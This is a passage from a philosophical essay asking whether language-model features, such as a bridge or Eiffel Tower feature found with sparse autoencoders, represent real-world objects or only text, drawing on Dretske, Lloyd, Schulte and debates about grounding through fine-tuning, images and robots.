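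|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian translation | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian in the Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian in the Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a Polish skier in three of these forms but not in Serbian Cyrillic. The selection favoured English and Russian, so the comparison with Serbian probably exaggerates the difference. It favoured neither Serbian alphabet, though, and the Serbian sentences differ only in their letters. Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text that were most common in training. English accounts for 40% to 45% of web pages in one large collection and Serbian for less than 0.3%. A more general feature may respond when a specific one fails, but Karne did not test this.

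Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, found that the writing system had a much greater effect. They looked for features associated with a particular language in several Llama and Gemma models, then converted text in languages such as Hindi into the Latin alphabet. The overlap between the features for the two versions was typically below 0.3, and the converted text shared almost no such features with English.

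This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.73 between the two Serbian alphabets, but the experiments differ in two ways. First, Verma and colleagues studied only features that identify a language, and many of these unsurprisingly respond to its letters, while Karne included every active feature. Second, Serbian readers use both alphabets, whereas a model rarely sees Hindi in the form that the conversion produced. The autoencoder's training data also matters. According to *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), autoencoders trained only on English text represent the connections between languages weakly or lose them.

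### Do features respond to both text and images?

Claude 3 Sonnet accepts images as well as text. Its Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to pictures of the bridge, even though Templeton and colleagues had trained their autoencoders only on text. Human concept cells similarly respond to both a person's photograph and written name. Templeton and colleagues did not measure how many features respond to both images and text.

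*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) looked for features that are active for both images and text in LLaVA 1.5, a model that processes image and text tokens in one sequence. For categories from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, it compared the 1% of features most active for the images with the 1% most active for the text. The two sets overlapped for most of the categories it examined, a result it describes as preliminary and qualitative.

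As with languages, the training data affects which features an autoencoder finds. To look for features that cover both text and images, *Line of Sight* (2025) therefore used 1.2 million captioned images and balanced the amounts of text and image data.

The number of shared features researchers find also depends on their method. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) examined four models, including CLIP, that place images and captions in the same vector space. It scored each feature from 0 (responds only to text) to 1 (responds only to images). Its own extraction method found many features near 0.5, which respond to both, while the other methods it tested found fewer.

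Images and text may activate different directions for the same concept. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) tested this by using features to match images with their captions. An autoencoder shared between images and text ranked the correct caption first for about 3% of images. A method that started with separate autoencoders for each reached 16% at its best setting. Even 16% is low, so the features lost much of the information that connects an image with its caption.

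### What activation and steering leave open

All these experiments measure which inputs activate a feature, what changing the feature does to the output, or both. Neither measurement determines what the feature is about. The Golden Gate Bridge feature might represent the bridge, text about the bridge, or the fact that words about the bridge are likely to come next. In all three cases, a Greek sentence about the bridge should activate the feature, and so should a passage that describes the bridge without naming it.

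Steering does not settle whether the feature represents the bridge or text about the bridge either, because the model's output is also text. If clamping the feature makes the model write about the bridge, that fits both interpretations equally well. Inputs and effects can also suggest different names for a feature. Tarng and colleagues found a feature that is active on tokens that often come just before the word "smile", and they named it "say smile" after what it makes the model write. A theory like Neander's, which starts from the causes a system responds to, might give this feature a different content from a theory like Millikan's, which starts from how the system uses the state.

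Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an experiment that comes closer to testing for a state of the world. Researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein connect such results to Dretske's idea that a state represents the world only if it carries information about it.

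The probe might have computed the board from the list of moves, so the model itself may not use any information about the board. Researchers can check this by changing the activity that the probe relies on. If they change a square from black to white and the model's next move fits the altered board, the model is using that information. But the moves completely determine the board, so whether a square is black is also a fact about the list of moves, and the edit changes the model's information about both.

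## Do different strings of text count as different routes to the same object?

Suppose a text-only language model has a feature, T, that is active when the input contains "Eiffel Tower", "la tour Eiffel", the misspelling "Eifel Towr" or the description "the iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built in Paris for the 1889 World's Fair". A real feature, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, behaved much like this. Dretske's argument would imply that T's content is the tower, because the tower is what these different strings have in common.

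### Where the routes separate

No single string is present whenever T is active, and the strings trace back to the tower through partly separate histories. Suppose an English tourist climbs the tower and writes a guidebook, and a French engineer inspects its girders and writes a report. Both texts enter the training data and help shape T, although neither writer has read the other. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the same kind of chain, in which cats cause people to write about them and the text then causes activity in the model.

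The chain is long and passes through people, but the same is true of many of the ways humans learn about things. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that people learn about quarks and ancient cities from books, diagrams and what others tell them. Nobody concludes from this that people cannot think about quarks.

But strings that look different sometimes have the same history. The table compares four texts with the name "Eiffel Tower" in the tourist's guidebook.

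| Text that activates T | Where its history separates from the guidebook's |
|---|---|
| "Eifel Towr", in a careless copy of the guidebook | At the copyist's keyboard |
| "la tour Eiffel", in a French translation of the guidebook | At the translator's desk |
| "la tour Eiffel", in the engineer's report | At the tower |
| A description by a traveller who saw the tower but never learned its name | At the tower |

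The misspelling makes the signals more varied but doesn't add a new route from the tower. If all of T's strings were copies and translations of one guidebook, every route from the tower to those strings would pass through the guidebook.

### What the feature carries information about

Suppose that when T is active, the input contains the English name 70% of the time, the French name 15%, a description 10% and a misspelling 5%. No string has a probability of 1 given T, so T passes the part of Dretske's 1981 test that excludes single signals.

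The tower itself fails the test because it is always there, so the probability that it stands in Paris is practically the same whether or not T is active. A snake is only sometimes ahead, so a state could carry the information that one is. Some facts about the tower do change, such as whether it is open today, but people write about the tower whether it is open or closed. T does vary with whether the input mentions the tower, but that is a fact about the text.

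*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives a more general version of this difficulty. People often write about things that are absent, past, future or fictional, so the occurrence of a word is a poor guide to whether the thing it names is present.

A defender of Dretske could reply that T is more like a name than a statement. The name "Eiffel Tower" is not true or false by itself, but it can be part of a sentence that is, such as "The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall". Perhaps T similarly contributes the tower to larger states that can be true or false. This seems reasonable, but the 1981 test cannot establish it, because T might instead contribute "the thing this text mentions".

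Dretske's primary representation does not help either. T's information about the tower depends on the link between the text and the tower, but its information about the text does not. The text therefore has primary representation, as the eardrum did in the doorbell example.

### Is the token sequence like the eye?

Every string reaches T through the token sequence, but this shared stage need not make the content proximal. Everything a one-eyed person sees passes through one retina, yet hardly anyone believes that such a person sees only retinal patterns.

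The English and French names for the tower consist of different tokens, which the model turns into different vectors, just as a disc at one metre and a disc at two metres produce different retinal images. The routes converge in the model's middle layers, where a text and its translation share the most features. The shared stage could still represent a broad proximal condition instead of the object, but this problem is no worse for the model than for vision. The viewer's state could mean that the retina has one of the patterns a disc makes, and T could mean that the input contains one of the strings that mention the tower.

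A person can do more about the shared stage, however. Someone who doubts what one eye sees can walk around the object or touch it. A text-only model can output a question, but any reply also comes as text.

The eye also responds to an object that is acting on it now. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, a reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, Cojocariu (issue dated 2023, published online 2026) stresses this difference by comparing a model with a frog watching a fly. The fly controls the firing of the frog's cells while it crosses the frog's view, and the firing stops if the fly disappears. Fires are among the remote causes of a model's state for "fire", because people who had seen fires wrote about them, but no fire controls that state now. Cojocariu calls the frog's relation to the fly causal coupling and the model's relation to fire causal ancestry.

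To illustrate the difference, Cojocariu imagines people who settle on Mars and take a model trained on Earth. For the settlers, "outside" soon means a place where they would die without a suit, and storms bring dust instead of rain. The model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air. Its associations change only when the settlers' writing enters the training data, so Cojocariu concludes that the model's states track text about a world rather than the world itself.

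The settlers could tell the model where they were, which might correct much of its advice. More importantly, people are often in the model's position. If the Eiffel Tower fell this afternoon, someone in Peru who hadn't heard would still believe it was standing. Their belief would still be about the tower, which is why it would be false. Coupling is a plausible requirement for perceiving something, but it is too strong a requirement for thinking about it.

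### A list that nobody could write out

Dretske's 1986 argument relied on animals whose list of signals can grow. Text seems to offer a similar list, because people can mention the tower in so many ways. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 10⁵⁰ strings of ten tokens. Even if only one in 10³⁰ activated T, 10²⁰ strings would do so, and a program that printed a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to list them.

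But the set is finite, because models accept inputs only up to a certain length. It is also fixed once training ends, because the model's weights determine whether a given string activates T. The set is too large to write out, but anyone with access to the model could check whether a string belongs to it. Dretske's argument requires the set to change, so a fixed set doesn't serve his purpose, however large it is. T is then in the same position as the sheltered kangaroo rat that never learns another sign of snakes.

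A user can still introduce a new name within a prompt, for example by typing "From now on, call the Eiffel Tower Bluebell" and later asking how tall Bluebell is. T might become active on the word "Bluebell", much as Claude 3 Sonnet's feature for addition responded to the function name "bar".

In the first version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) counted this as genuine learning. They cited research showing that learning within a prompt works like a virtual form of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. They also noted that the weights do not change, so nothing the model learns this way persists.

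This is probably not the learning Dretske needed. The instruction and the later question form one long string, which was already a string that would activate T before anyone typed it. "Bluebell" on its own does not activate T in a new conversation. Strictly, then, no new string has been added to the list of those that activate T.

One could say the same of the rat by treating everything it has ever seen, heard and smelled as a single long input. Its brain at birth would then determine how it responds to each possible history, and it would never learn anything. We say the rat learns because its brain stays changed after the earlier smells and sounds have gone. The model, by contrast, depends on the instruction remaining in its input. This difference is real but may not matter for content, since a forgetful person who had to keep checking a note could still use the nickname to talk about the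 tower.

A bigger problem is how the new name becomes linked to T. "Bluebell" activates T because the user has connected it with "Eiffel Tower", which already activated T. An opponent can describe this as linking one string to another, as the rat links sights, sounds and smells.

Further training is closer to what Dretske described. If newspapers adopted the nickname and developers trained the model on their articles, the weights would change and "Bluebell" might come to activate T without any instruction. But next-token training reinforces whatever helps predict text, so it would link the nickname to T just as readily if every article were part of a hoax about a tower that did not exist.

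Further training might also change T. Researchers identify features in a model at one time, and after more training the direction closest to T might respond to somewhat different texts. Dretske's argument works only if one type of state stays the same while the list of signals that can produce it grows, so researchers would first have to show that the later direction is still T.

### Several words at once

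Lloyd's theory requires signals that occur together. Any one of the strings is enough to activate T, so as alternatives they fail his first condition. The description does better because it contains several clues. "Iron", "tower", "Paris" and "1889" each fit many things but together fit one, just as Squint's two detectors together pick out a lamp where their fields cross. If changing T changes what the model writes, T also meets Lloyd's condition that a representation must have some effect.

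Under Lloyd's remaining condition, T represents the most probable single event on which the signals depend. The clues occur together because somebody was thinking of the tower. Suppose that of 1,000 inputs with such a description, 980 come from people thinking of the tower, only 150 of whom have seen it, and the other 20 come from programs that generate text. Given T, the probability is .98 that a writer was thinking of the tower and .15 that a writer had seen it.

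The mere fact that the tower stands in Paris is more probable than either, but T does not change its probability, so it does not meet Lloyd's basic requirement. His rule therefore selects the writer's thought. The tower affects the words only through people, and the rule favors the nearer event, as it does with the light on its way to Squint.

### What else the strings have in common

The occasions that count for T on Schulte's theory are the training steps at which T's activity helped the model predict text. No single string was present at all of these steps, so T passes the part of Schulte's test that depends on variation. But several things other than the tower are also candidates for what T represents.

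| Possible content | Present on all those occasions? | Natural? |
|---|---|---|
| One particular string | No | Yes |
| Any one of the strings | Yes | No, because it is an enormous disjunction |
| The pattern of words that usually surround the strings | Yes | Unclear |
| What people have thought about the tower | Yes | Yes |
| The tower | Yes, as a remote cause | Yes |

The tower is the furthest from T, so Schulte's immediacy condition favors people's thoughts about the tower, and perhaps the pattern of words, over the tower itself. For the toad, he could exclude a shared stage inside the brain by considering only external causes. That restriction does not help here, because texts and their writers are outside the model. Schulte could also say that his theory does not apply to T, since he intended it for sensory perception.

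The obvious candidate for the shared proximal property at issue in Balthazar's objection is the words that usually surround the signals. Suppose "Paris" appears within 20 words of the English name 30% of the time, of the French name 35% and of a description 40%, but in only 0.1% of other passages of that length. "Paris" is then at least 300 times as likely near any of these strings as in other passages. Anyone could count this in a collection of texts without knowing anything about the model, so the property is not trivial in the way that worried Fodor and Pylyshyn. It also helps explain why training produced T, since a model predicts text better if it gives "Paris" a higher probability after all these strings.

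But unlike the brightness ratios in Balthazar's example, this property is not part of the present signal. The ratios are in the light that reaches the eye, whereas the usual neighbours of "la tour Eiffel" are in other texts. Those neighbours explain why the system responds as it does, just as the rat's earlier experiences with a smell explain its response.

Most possible strings have no usual neighbours, because nobody has written them. A collection of 100 trillion tokens contains at most about 10¹⁴ different strings of ten tokens, out of 10⁵⁰ possible ones. T may be active on a description that nobody has written before. The words likely to surround that description depend on what people would probably write, which depends on what they believe about the tower. Estimating those words from the statistics of shorter phrases would also require a model of language.

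*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts both of these rivals, each for a different stage of training. It argues that a model's features represent co-occurrence statistics after the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning, a later stage that adjusts the model's answers, then redirects the features towards human beliefs, as people express them in texts and in their judgements of the model's output. On this view T would never be about the tower, though the paper adds that a model can have some abilities that concern the world, including understanding, without having states about the world.

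Other accounts take any content to be about text. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that if models have any implicit beliefs, these are about statistical correlations between tokens, because models learn only to predict tokens. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, treats the whole model as a representation of a class of appropriate texts, which its makers construct.

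Human beliefs are the stronger rival, because they could explain why so many unfamiliar strings lead to T. But being the nearest common source does not make something the content. Socrates left no writings, and almost everything we know about him comes from a few people who wrote about him. Their beliefs are the nearest common source of ours, but our beliefs are about Socrates rather than what Plato thought.

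A natural explanation is that readers inherit the content of what they read, and Plato's words were already about Socrates. If T inherits its content in the same way, T is about the tower because "Eiffel Tower" already names the tower. In that case, the variety of the strings would not explain T's content, because one string would be enough. A person can read the name once and start wondering how tall the tower is. Inheritance also needs its own explanation, because a photocopier can reproduce the name without having any state that is about the tower.

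### Can training select for facts?

Coelho Mollo and Millière offer an explanation that does not depend on the number of strings. In its final form, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, in a looser sense than Dretske's, and it must have been selected for carrying that information during the system's history. The indirect link to the world through human writing is meant to satisfy the first condition.

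For the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning. People rate a model's answers for accuracy, among other things, and training strengthens the internal states that led to good ratings. If T helps the model answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and raters reward this answer because it is true, training has favoured T because it carries information about the tower.

They are more cautious about training on prediction alone. They think it may sometimes be enough in domains with strict rules, such as board games, where keeping track of the board helps a model predict the next move. Goldstein and Levinstein are more optimistic, and suggest that representing physics could help a model predict the words in a physics textbook. They add that a capable model might form hypotheses about what produced the text it receives, as scientists do about things too small to see, though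 they admit there is little direct evidence for this.

Williams shows how the two stages of training can set different standards. Suppose the capital of Poland moves from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard. "Warsaw" is then a mistake if a model's task is to name the capital, but a success if its task is to predict the next word, because most people would still write it. Williams assigns the second task to models trained only on prediction, since that training would never penalise a likely falsehood. Fine-tuning, however, tends to penalise false answers because they are false.

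Cojocariu disagrees about fine-tuning, arguing that the model borrows its connection to the world from the rater. The rater compares an answer with her own beliefs, and the model receives only a number. A frog whose cells misfire goes hungry, so the animal that training or evolution shapes is itself in contact with flies. In fine-tuning, by contrast, the model changes but only the rater is in contact with the world.

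Williams's own example supports this objection. A rater who has not heard about Kraków will reward "Warsaw" and penalise the true answer. Suppose raters are right about 95 facts out of 100. Training then rewards the true answer in 95 cases and a false one in 5, but in all 100 it rewards the answer the raters believe. This is the distality problem again, with the rater's belief as the proximal cause of the reward and the fact as the distal one.

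A state can borrow its standard and still be about the world. When a handler trains a dog to find truffles, the handler decides when the dog gets a reward, but the dog learns about truffles (or their smell), not about the handler's beliefs. However, the dog can smell the truffles for itself.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could use Neander's distinction between means and ends. Developers reward what raters believe as a means of getting true answers. In the 2023 version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière draw a similar contrast between a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, and ultimate functions such as producing true statements. This may well give T a distal content. But the function then seems to depend partly on what developers want, as a fuel gauge's function does. This dependence is easier to accept for a machine than for an animal, though Dretske was looking for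 a different kind of function. The means-and-ends reasoning would also apply to a feature that responded to only one string.

Williams explores a different basis for content, the match between relations inside a model and relations in the world. In some models, for example, the internal states for places are arranged like a map. Such matches are easy to find, so Williams requires that the match explain the model's success. Word statistics may provide a competing explanation, because people tend to mention neighbouring places together.

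Williams proposes testing whether a model's internal states reflect the world or word statistics by changing those states where the two diverge. For example, "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital. Researchers could move the states closer to the real relation between countries and capitals, or closer to the word statistics, and see which change improves the model's performance more. In a 2023 experiment that Williams describes, researchers pushed two models' internal estimates of cities' locations away from the truth, and the models became worse at naming the cities' countries, but the experiment did not make the comparison with word statistics. Even that comparison would not show whether the models reflect where cities are or where people believe they are, when those beliefs are true.

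### What would images and sensors add?

A photograph of the Eiffel Tower is formed by light that the tower reflected. The photographer points the camera, but their beliefs about the tower do not determine its shape in the picture. If T responds to photographs as well as text, not every route passes through what somebody believed and wrote. The routes through text and photographs separate at the tower itself, so they support Dretske's argument better than any collection of strings does.

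The rival statistical explanation can also account for photographs, however. Models often learn to connect images with words from captions, and captions for photographs of the tower often include "Paris". The photographs and the names therefore still appear with many of the same words.

The model also turns an image into vectors before combining it with text. Goldstein and Levinstein think that placing images and words in a single vector space gives models some of the sensory connection that critics say they lack. The common format is not a problem in itself. The optic and auditory nerves both carry electrical impulses, and nobody concludes from this that people perceive only impulses.

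It matters more whether the routes first meet at T. If an earlier part of the model turns the photograph into much the same vector as the words "Eiffel Tower", the routes meet there, and that earlier state becomes another rival to the tower as the thing T represents.

A live camera would give a robot input that depends on whether the tower is currently in front of it, which text and old photographs cannot do. A state that was active only when the robot faced the tower could carry the information that the tower was ahead. It could also show constancy by staying the same as the robot moved and the image changed.

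T would not be such a state, because it would also be active whenever somebody typed the name. If only 100 of every 1,000 activations came from a camera facing the tower, the probability that the tower was in view when T was active would be .1. The text routes are some evidence that T is not about a pattern of pixels, but they also prevent T from indicating that the tower is present. In this respect T would resemble the human cell that responded both to Halle Berry's face and to her name.

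Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a system needs neither images nor a body to have states about the world, and that neither is enough to give it such states. In the 2023 version of their paper, they defend this with an imaginary implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives. A model is trained on the recordings to predict what comes next. Its states could have as many routes to an object as a person's do, but they do not think this settles whether the states are about the object, because the model has only recordings of other people's contact with it. On their theory, the answer depends on what training selected the states for, not on the number of routes.

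For the same reason, attaching a language model to a robot adds nothing if the model never learns from what the robot does. They see more promise in recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language, and the robot's position and actions. Training preserves some of these systems' internal states because they help choose successful actions. If a robot reaches for a cup and misses, and training then weakens the states that led to the mistake, that change depends on where the cup was, regardless of what any rater believed.

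Cojocariu would still object that a camera only adds data. On this view, a connection to the world has to develop through a series of encounters that matter to an organism and that it has from its own place in the world. Training on large batches of recordings does not provide such encounters. This may be a reason to deny that the robot represents anything, but it is no reason to think that, if the robot does represent something, it represents the pixels rather than the cup.
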